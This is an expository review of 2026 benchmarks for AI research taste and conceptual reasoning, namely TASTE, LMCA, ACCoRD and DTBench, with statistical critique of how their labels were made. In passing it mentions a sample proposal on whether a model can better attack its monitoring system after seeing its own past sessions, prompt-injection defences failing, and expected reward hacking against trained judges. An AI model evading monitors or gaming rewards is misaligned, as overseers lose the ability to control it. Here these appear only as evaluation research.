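The hypothetical example of research proposals assumed that the consensus was wrong on 20% of pairs. In this study the practitioners' consensus was wrong on 52%, so a model that copied it would have been no more accurate than a coin toss. The practitioners may still have had some slight skill that 50 tests were too few to detect.

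### Forecasting experiments in 2026

Later work also suggests that past results are good training data. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), the best predictions about research ideas have come from models trained on past outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its labels from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark results, and found that small trained models matched or outperformed frontier models. Errors in the leaderboards may have affected the labels, and the study covered only language processing.

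General models are also improving, but slowly. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well they predict the scores of experiments that people and models proposed while working on research tasks. Their prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, released in late 2023. For comparison, predicting that an experiment will match the best score so far in its series gives an error of 0.561.

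In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models read a recent paper, proposed small experiments and predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set. A separate system then attempted every experiment. Other models audited the proposals and often judged them sound, valuable and new. But the proposing models' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their predictions, since the same model did about as well when it saw only the original paper and the written plans. The study had no human forecasters for comparison and ran each condition only once.

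### What changes when the label is a result

When labels come from results, a model scores higher for correcting an error that experts share. A model trained on these labels can also learn to correct such errors, because its training data no longer contains them.

Results can also mislead because researchers choose which benchmarks to report and may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A method can also win because of a flaw in the benchmark. These problems affect Wen and colleagues' labels, but other researchers can investigate them by repeating the experiment under fairer conditions, whereas repeating a vote among people who share a bias would not expose the bias.

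Judging ideas by results also takes much more work. Si and colleagues needed over 4,400 hours to carry out 43 ideas, while Tong and colleagues obtained their 720,341 labels from existing records. Automation can reduce the work where a computer can run the whole experiment. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carried out ideas for training language models and used the results as a reward. Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas that worked reliably.

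An experimental label can show which of two methods scores higher on a benchmark, but not whether the problem was worth working on. Citations partly reflect researchers' judgment of that, but they also reflect fashion and visibility. Testing a problem's importance by experiment might take decades, with no agreed measure of success, so researchers may have to rely on approval for that part of taste.

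Researchers could test whether learning from citations improves the part of judgment that experiments can check. They could give Tong and colleagues' judge the pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues used, with the results removed, and ask it which idea in each pair would work better. If the judge beat the same model without the citation training, it would have learned something from citations beyond what researchers like to cite.

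## TASTE, a test of agreement with AI safety researchers

Carrying out a research idea takes months, and in AI safety the result may not show whether the idea was good, because many ideas concern risks from systems that nobody has built yet. Baig and colleagues therefore based their benchmark, TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), on researchers' opinions of proposals. Released in August 2026, it contains 92 pairs of proposals. A model earns a point each time it picks the proposal that an experienced AI safety researcher preferred.

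### Writing the proposals

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows in the program spend four months on an AI safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have prompted it. In one question, a developer tests a model against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The defences keep scoring well on benchmarks, but new kinds of attack get through once the model is in use. The developer asks what research would help.

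Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, including some they had written themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, in batches of four, and the team then used language models to narrow them down:

1. A grader kept the best proposal in each batch, which left 20 per question.
2. A model rated how closely each of the 20 resembled the human-written proposals, as a rough measure of quality.
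3. An Opus 4.6 agent chose three of the 20, with people advising on diversity.
4. The system wrote ten polished versions of each proposal, and a judge model picked one.

This left 135 proposals of about 250 words each. One is to test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully if it has seen records of its own earlier sessions under that system. The test would compare the model's success with and without the records.

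### Scoring, discussion and filtering

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Scoring and discussion together took two and a half hours for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal.

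Baig and colleagues then formed pairs from proposals that the same researcher had scored, including proposals for different questions, and applied three filters:

- The researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion.
- The two scores differed by at least 2 points.
- No proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The first two filters left 166 pairs, and the cap on repeats reduced them to 92. In 74 of these, the proposals answer different questions.

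Each gold label, the answer that counts as correct, is one researcher's preference. All the labels came from six of the ten researchers, and one of the six supplied 38, or two-fifths of the benchmark. A model that learned this person's habits could therefore gain points on that part of the benchmark.

### How often the researchers agreed

The team tested the labels by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. This prevents partners from raising the agreement rate by talking each other into the same mistake.

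| Preferences tested | Agreement with the other discussion pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seemed to help only where researchers ended up highly confident, and the evidence for that is weak. The 59% and 68% come from 70 and 58 comparisons, so each has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion adds something averaging doesn't, but that figure comes from only 44 comparisons. For the researcher who supplied the most labels, discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement only from 59% to 62%.

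Requiring a gap of 2 points made more difference, raising agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions. The cap then brought the estimate for the whole benchmark to 77%.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so to calculate that last figure, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from one of the two people who had scored it but had not discussed it with the label's author. If A is labeled better than B, and the scores drawn are 3 for A and 2 for B, the scores agree with the label. If both scores are 3, the pair is dropped. Seven pairs were dropped this way, and the scores agreed with the label on 77.4% of the other 85. If the pairs removed by the cap had been chosen at random, the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%.

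This method probably understates how well researchers agree, since proposal A may go to a strict scorer and proposal B to a generous one. In their blog post about the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional figure of 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

### Why they disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 summarise and classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

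| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Doubt about how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

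About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text, or one researcher having read a paper the other hasn't. The first two are rater noise, and researchers can often clear them up by talking. They can also tell each other about papers only one of them has read. Different expectations are harder to resolve by talking, but an experiment could show who was right.

Researchers who agree on every fact may still prefer different proposals because they weigh the criteria differently. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a weighted sum, plus rules for special cases. Suppose proposal A is 2 points better than B on novelty but 1 point worse on generality. A researcher who weights the two equally prefers A, because 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who gives generality three times the weight prefers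 B, because 2 − 3 = −1. In the paper, seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and some had opposite preferences on the same pair. If both sets of weights are reasonable, neither preference is a mistake, and a gold label from one researcher partly records that person's priorities.

Baig and colleagues had already seen how opinions can diverge. In December 2025 they picked their two favourites from 40 proposals by a different AI system and entered them in the real selection for the Fellows Program. They didn't say that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

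### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. In the main version of the test, they asked each model to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher, and told it to predict that person's taste, not its own. They showed it the proposals in both orders, with and without the questions that prompted them, and averaged its answers.

Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Most of the rest were close to 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning effort. More reasoning also raised its score from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time, and no other model improved in both settings.

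The team also varied what the models were given. The main version included the rubric (the scoring instructions that the researchers had used). Other versions added examples of the researchers' scores and comments, left out the rubric, or asked for the model's own judgment.

| Model | Main version | No rubric or examples | Examples only | Rubric and examples | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
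| Fable 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 58% | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 46% | 35% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 46% | 53% | 54% | 47% |

Examples helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 do worse. Opus 5 did better when it gave its own opinion than when it tried to predict the researcher's. We need to know how much scores vary by chance before drawing strong conclusions from such differences.

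### What 92 pairs can show

A model that guesses has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 points. About 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%, and nearly every result in the main test falls in that range.

Fable 5 is at the top of that range, but it is the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The headline result is therefore weak evidence that any model can do the task. The 74 pairs of proposals for different questions provide better evidence. Fable 5 scored 69% on those pairs when it could see the questions, which is more than three standard errors above chance, though it is also the best of many results.

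TASTE cannot reliably rank the models. If two models make unrelated errors, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so even Fable 5's 9-point lead over Opus 5 could be luck. Halving that standard error would take about 370 independent pairs.

TASTE is better at separating models from people. The researchers' score of 77% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gap between the researchers and a model at 50% is about four times its standard error, and the gap between the researchers and Fable 5 is about two and a half times its standard error.

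These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but many pairs share a proposal. If a researcher gives a proposal a 5, it can be paired with every proposal that researcher gave 3 or less, and anyone who agrees about that one proposal is likely to be right on all of those pairs. Four proposals appear ten times each, so 40 of the 92 pairs contain one of them. On the other 52 pairs, the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The remaining gap of 8 points is smaller than its standard error. Most models seem to predict these labels less well than other researchers do, but for Fable 5 the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

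### Where the models went wrong

Some models' answers depended heavily on which proposal came first. Swapping the order changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by 25 points on average. Fable 5's changed by 4 points, no more than when the team repeated the question in the same order. Models with larger order effects tended to score lower, even though the team averaged over both orders. Averaging cancels a preference for the first position, but little useful information remains if that preference mostly determined the model's answer.

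Models also paid too much attention to the motivating question. Under the rubric, raters were supposed to accept that every proposal answered its question well enough and judge the content. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. On the 18 same-question pairs, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Across five models, hiding the question raised the score on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

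The models failed to follow an instruction here, but they may not have judged the research badly. The developer whose defences against prompt injection keep failing would want research on that problem, and might reasonably choose the proposal that best answers the question. So part of the low score comes from a rule about what researchers should ignore.

The team also had models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' choices closely followed their ratings of importance, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83, but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Ratings of novelty predicted the labels better (0.36 to 0.51), although the models mostly ignored novelty when choosing.

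A developer could probably raise a model's score by training it to give novelty more weight. This would improve its judgment only if the researchers were right to favour new ideas. In Si and colleagues' study, the AI ideas lost their lead in novelty once researchers had carried them out.

### What a score of 77% would mean

A model that scored 77% on TASTE would match the labels about as often as other researchers' scores do, which would be good evidence that it can predict a typical researcher's opinion. But 77% would be an easier target than it looks, since agreement was 83% where one person had scored both proposals.

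A model with a higher score would not necessarily have better judgment than the researchers. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by being consistent (see the worked example on the agreement ceiling). It could also raise its score by learning the habits of the researcher who supplied 38 labels. Some models tried this when they were given examples. In its justification, one model described that researcher as a conservative scorer who marks down ideas that rely on synthetic data, and predicted the verdict from that. Baig and colleagues regarded such reasoning as a flawed shortcut and left the examples out of the main test.

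We can check whether the peculiarities of the individual researchers who supplied the labels explain Fable 5's low score. On 63 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, and on 16 pairs most opposed it. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the first group and 56% of the second. It therefore agreed with the majority of the other researchers on about 47 of these 79 pairs, or 60%, which is no better than its score against the labels.

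*TasteVal* criticizes TASTE for scoring models against experts' preferences instead of actual outcomes, so even a perfect score would not show that the preferred proposals were better. The criticism has force because the scores of proposals revealed little about the finished projects in Si and colleagues' small study. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study also had only about ten minutes per proposal and nothing to compare their verdicts with.

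### What the filters remove

Filtering was necessary because when researchers had weak or medium confidence after discussion, others agreed with them less than half the time. Labels from those judgments would have been little better than random.

But the filters also remove most of the hard choices. Every pair has a gap of at least 2 points, so the test never includes a choice between a proposal that scored 5 and one that scored 4. A research programme with many applicants puts much of its effort into such choices. The confidence filter also removes topics researchers felt unsure about, which are where a better judge could teach them the most. Some disputed pairs remain because a label needs only one confident researcher, but the benchmark gives no reason to think that researcher was right.

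Filtering for agreement also can't remove errors the researchers share. They came from two organisations and used the same rubric, which described top-scoring ideas as ones that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Researchers who apply the same standard will agree more often, whether or not it identifies the most valuable research.

Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it considered worse, so the benchmark may contain few differences that a similar model could detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher's score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance, and that models can detect only one of them. A model that ranked proposals by that part would agree with the researcher on 75% of random pairs. If filtering removed 90% of the variance in that part, the same model would agree on only about 60%.

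Opus 4.6 scored 45% on TASTE, which fits this explanation, but a model with no relevant ability would score about the same. Models from other companies also scored near chance, and filtering can explain their scores only if their tastes resemble that of Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare filtered proposals with ones that Opus 4.6 had written without the full procedure. The researchers chose each kind about half the time, but they agreed with each other only about half the time, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering improved the proposals. A clearer test would be to collect labels for unfiltered proposals just as carefully and see whether the models' scores rise.

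The filtered set still suits some purposes. A research team that already uses Opus 4.6 to screen its proposals needs to know whether a second judge can choose well among those that are left. TASTE measures that better than it measures a model's overall judgment of research.

### Tests of newer models

The newest model Baig and colleagues tested is Opus 5, released in July 2026. Later models have had mixed results on other tests of research taste.

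TasteVal measures how efficiently a model designs experiments. The model proposes them, a separate coding model runs them, and a test score measures the result. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Across the benchmark's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best of the experts who tried each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is evidence of judgment that does not depend on anyone's approval. But TasteVal uses problems chosen for their quick, measurable feedback, while TASTE is about research that lacks it.

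*rTaste* comes closer to testing choices between proposals, because its models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, also ranked each set of five experiments before seeing any results. The model's first choice matched the auditing models' top choice more often than a random pick would have, but there was no evidence that it did so more often than the experiment the model had written down first. Although the auditing models had seen the results, their ranking was still a matter of opinion.

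*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that when models disagree with researchers, they are not noticing good ideas that people overlook. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the published papers, especially on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which the study takes as a sign that they were weaker rather than overlooked. However, the experts were predicting success, and they might have underrated a good idea that the whole field had overlooked.

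### Standing in for researchers' feedback

Baig and colleagues argue that a model which predicts experts' judgments well could substitute for their feedback in real work and so speed up safety research. This defense of the benchmark doesn't require them to show that the researchers are right. Scoring and discussing the 135 proposals took about 90 hours of researchers' time, and a model could do the scoring in minutes. If it matched the labels as often as another researcher does, a team could use it to discard weak proposals and have its experts review only the rest.

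The strength of this defence depends on how the team uses the predictions. Discarding the worst tenth of a set of ordinary proposals puts little pressure on the predictor. Training a model to write proposals that the predictor scores highly could lead to over-optimisation, as it did with the Reddit summaries, even if the predictor does well on TASTE.

A model that replaced the researchers would also repeat their shared mistakes across many more decisions. A researcher who recommends a project that fails can learn from the failure and judge the next proposal differently, but a model that has only learned to predict past verdicts will keep making the same recommendation unless somebody feeds the projects' results back into its training.

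## Conceptual arguments rated by experts

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if, roughly, nobody has access to the correct answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Examples include whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory and whether people have free will. No experiment would settle these questions, whereas researchers could in principle settle many disputes over a research proposal by carrying it out.

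The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset tests how well models judge conceptual arguments. It contains position texts (from single claims to long essays), critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. A model rates the same critiques and is scored on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

The design assumes that people can judge an argument more easily than a conclusion, especially when they see the argument in context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Bob objects that the theory fails when amounts of welfare are infinite. This objection is sound in general, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. Bob could also object that utilitarianism conflicts with common intuitions about killing one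 person to save several. This objection is more central, but it depends on intuitions that Alice may not share. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on these strengths and weaknesses of Bob's objections.

Cooper and colleagues point out that few big debates in philosophy have been settled, but that both sides often accept the same arguments as important. This suggests that experts agree more readily about arguments than about conclusions, so their ratings of arguments should be less noisy. They could still share errors, since philosophers who learned from the same textbooks may overrate the same arguments. And someone who rated every argument correctly could still weigh them badly when drawing a conclusion.

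### Seven ratings for each critique

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- **Centrality:** how much it would damage the position if the claims under dispute were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can work out what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
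- **Single issue:** whether it keeps to one objection.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

Multiplying strength by centrality estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. If centrality is 0.5 and strength is 0.6, the product is 0.3, and a reader who had been certain of the position should now be 70% confident. The rater starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating. Raters often cannot tell whether a critique is a strong objection to a minor claim or a weak objection to a major one, so the researchers compare models with experts on the product rather than on strength and centrality separately.

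Under the rubric, appeals to authority have no strength, so a critique of dualism scores 0 if its only argument is that most philosophers reject it. A critique therefore can't earn points by reporting what experts approve, although an expert still decides how much its argument is worth.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers have long debated whether a moral conclusion can follow from facts alone, or an "ought" from an "is". One position text claims to show that it can:

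1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the position text, both premises are factual, since one is that a person holds certain beliefs and the other is that those beliefs are true.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another locates the "ought" in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three experts gave these overall ratings, and the researchers also report how Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique:

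| Where the critique finds the "ought" | Oesterheld | Cooper | Nguyen | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Second premise | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not reported |

The first critique fails because the first premise only reports a belief. A person who thinks that nothing is morally required can still accept that Aunt Dahlia thinks otherwise. Opus 4 correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but concluded that it "smuggles in normative content" and rated the critique fully correct. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing the model examples of rated critiques prevents some of these failures.

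Anyone can confirm this mistake by working through the argument, so the experts' low ratings are strong evidence that the critique is bad. Their high ratings of the other critique are easier to dispute. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise might be true of an aunt with no moral beliefs, in which case it would imply nothing about what anyone ought to do. Neither premise would then be a moral claim, and the moral conclusion would come only from combining them. The experts may have a good answer, but if they don't, all three overrated the critique, and a model that gave it 0.6 would lose points even though its rating was right.

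The paper's main measure is the share of critique pairs that a model puts in the wrong order, weighted by how far apart the expert rated them. Reversing the two critiques above counts for 1.00 by Cooper's ratings, while reversing two that she rated 0.45 and 0.43 counts for only 0.02. GPT-5 did best of the models tested in 2025, averaging 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers.

### One main rater

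Emery Cooper, a researcher who specialises in conceptual questions, supplied nearly all the ratings in the paper. This was still true after the dataset grew, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report:

| | Paper of September 2025 | Release of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
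| Critiques that Cooper did not rate | 5 | 16 |

Each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an earlier version of the dataset. Few of the critiques in that version were about AI safety or decision theory, the subjects the team cared about most.

Three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the same critiques, so their ratings can be compared with Cooper's first ones. The gap in the table is a weighted average across the dimensions, with half the weight on the overall rating.

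| Colleague | Shared critiques | Colleague's average gap from Cooper | GPT-5's average gap from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Cooper's ratings are therefore not just her personal taste, since people who knew the rubric came closer to them than the best model did.

In a further test, these four people each rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument itself. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. Before the discussion, she rechecked most of them without seeing the others' ratings, and the gap fell to 0.077. Much of her initial error was apparently noise that rechecking could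 remove.

After discussion, almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters agreed about a critique's strength even though they held opposite views on its conclusion, which supports the idea that people can judge arguments separately from conclusions.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the position text says that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed them at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35, while three colleagues rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling they found the comparison, and such intuitions often depend on the conclusion a person already favours. A model that sided with the three colleagues would have lost points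 in the paper's main ranking, which used only Cooper's ratings.

Conclusions can also affect ratings through background knowledge. One position text argues that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique replies that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find that view appealing, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters did not always agree on how much those objections should count against the critique.

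Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments greatly reduces subjectivity but cannot eliminate it, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. All the raters were on the research team or helping it. The checks show that Cooper's ratings are close to those of a small group who share a rubric and many interests. Philosophers outside that group could test whether its members make the same mistakes.

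### Scoring well without following the argument

Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could probably do well on LMCA "in meaningless ways". About half of the paper's critiques came from language models, and these were weak more often than the rest. Long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. A model could therefore guess a critique's rating by recognising who wrote it. The raters were not normally told who wrote a critique, but they could often tell when a model had, so they may have relied on the same cue.

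*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* investigates this problem by training Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the LMCA ratings. Before training, the model greatly overrated some bad critiques. Among the critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, it rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at least 0.9. After training, it rated none of them that high.

The untrained model may have rated fluent, confident writing too highly. But the dataset may contain more misleading examples than usual, because the LMCA team used model judges to choose which model-written critiques to include and kept some that the judges had wrongly rated highly.

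The project reworded the test critiques to check whether the trained model had only learned to recognise a style, and most of the improvement remained. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first, but longer training on one split of the data reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin. So the gain doesn't depend on the exact wording. The model could still be using cues that survive a paraphrase, such as a vague complaint that the position ignores complexity. Learning to mark down that complaint is an improvement, but it takes much less skill than finding the flaw in the argument about Aunt Dahlia.

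That longer training used only 262 critiques, which seems too few to teach a model philosophy. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* concludes that the model largely had the ability already and that the ratings drew it out, much as weak labels did in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. The model may instead have learned Cooper's particular standards. Either change would raise its agreement with her, and only ratings by other people could distinguish the two.

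A developer could then use the trained judge to reward a model that writes arguments. The researchers expect reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation, to be a major challenge.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which it developed in collaboration with Anthropic:

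CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

Each part is scored from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect score. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

Cooper and colleagues estimate from how well experts agree that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. If two experts' ratings contain equal amounts of independent noise, a maximum score of 85 implies a correlation between them of 0.85², or about 0.72. With LMCA capped at 85, the highest possible score on the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or about 91.

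Like any ceiling estimated from agreement between raters, this one accounts for noise in their ratings but not for errors they share, so a score of 85 is not the upper limit of good judgment.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027 if the trend continues.

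LMCA makes up 60% of the index, so most of a model's score still depends on approval. The other two parts depend on it much less.

### Consistency as a partial outside check

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. It asks separate copies of the model for probabilities or preferences, so one copy cannot adjust its answer to match another's. The dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by models. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves.

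One constraint is that a claim must be at least as probable as the same claim combined with another:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose one copy of the model gives a 30% probability that eating meat is wrong, and another gives a 40% probability that eating meat is wrong and animals have rights. These answers can't both be right, because the second claim can be true only if the first is.

Someone who treated these probabilities as fair prices would pay $0.40 for a bet that returns $1 if A and B are both true, and would sell a $1 bet on A for $0.30. That person would lose money whatever the truth about meat and animal rights. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses such sure-loss bets on models' answers, along with money pumps, which exploit inconsistent preferences through a series of trades. For example, someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a small fee for each swap and end up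 with the original item.

Restoring consistency can also make the model more accurate, even when nobody knows the answer. The table compares the original probabilities with revised probabilities of 35% for both claims. Squared error is the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), added up over the two claims.

| What is true | Loss on the bets | Squared error at 30% and 40% | Squared error at 35% and 35% |
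|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $0.10 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| A but not B | $1.10 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not A | $0.10 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The revised answers have a smaller error in every case. This is an exception to the sceptical argument, because the calculation doesn't use anyone's opinion about eating meat.

However, the gain depends on how the model becomes consistent. It could also satisfy the constraint by raising the probability of A to 90%, which would increase the squared error to 0.97 if A is false. A model can therefore get a higher ACCoRD score while its beliefs become less accurate. The test can show that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but not which one. It also cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other, such as those of an astrologer who gives coherent probabilities about the influence of the planets.

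*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses another form of self-consistency. A model tries to produce something that meets a given criterion, then judges in a second call whether the result meets it. A model that wrongly thought "begging the question" meant prompting a question could write a faulty example, approve it and pass. Inconsistency is still informative. Cooper and colleagues treat frequent inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them.

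### Decision theory questions with agreed answers

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contains 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which somebody can predict a model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper independently checked every answer.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 90% of the time offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor expected, so the expected value of taking the closed box alone is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and that of taking both is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in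 the closed box.

Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but they can work out what each theory recommends. The experts' answers to such questions are more like an answer key in mathematics than like Cooper's ratings. Two experts could still misread a question in the same way, but anyone who knows the theory can repeat the reasoning.

According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so scores on this part of the index can't rise much further. The result shows that the best models can apply theories to unusual situations, but not that they can tell which theory to believe.

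The benchmark also has 130 unscored questions about models' attitudes, such as whether they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Agreement among models on these questions would be weak evidence that their answers are correct. In the informal test described in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, models gave the same answers to contested puzzles, including taking one box, and the post suggests that they may have picked up these answers from their training data. Models' attitudes can also shift as a side effect of other training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid risk, and the models' agreement with evidential decision theory fell somewhat.

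### Why models do better here than on research proposals

Opus 5 leads the index but scored close to chance on TASTE, where the best model, Fable 5, reached only 60%. If TASTE results are put on a scale like the index's, with guessing at 0 and perfect agreement at 100, Fable 5 scores 20 and the researchers, who reached 77%, score 54. The two scales are not strictly comparable because most of the index is a correlation, but the contrast is large.

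One explanation is that a critique and its position text contain most of what a judge needs. A model can find the flaw in the Aunt Dahlia argument by reading it carefully, but the value of a research proposal depends on whether the method will work and what other researchers have already tried. When Baig and colleagues announced TASTE on LessWrong, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If this explanation is the main one, models have become better at judging reasoning but still lack the knowledge or experience to predict how research will turn out.

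The two tests also contain different mixtures of good and bad work. The average LMCA critique has an overall rating of only a little over 0.3, and many are plainly bad. TASTE contains only proposals that had already passed several rounds of selection by models. A wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Under standard statistical assumptions, a judge whose ratings correlate at 0.7 with the experts' would correlate at only about 0.44 on a set with half the spread in expert ratings. So models may be good at rejecting weak arguments but poor at choosing between strong ones, and the gap between the benchmarks may have little to do with the difference between philosophy and research. But the LMCA team deliberately added critiques on which its best model judges disagreed, so not all of the dataset is easy.

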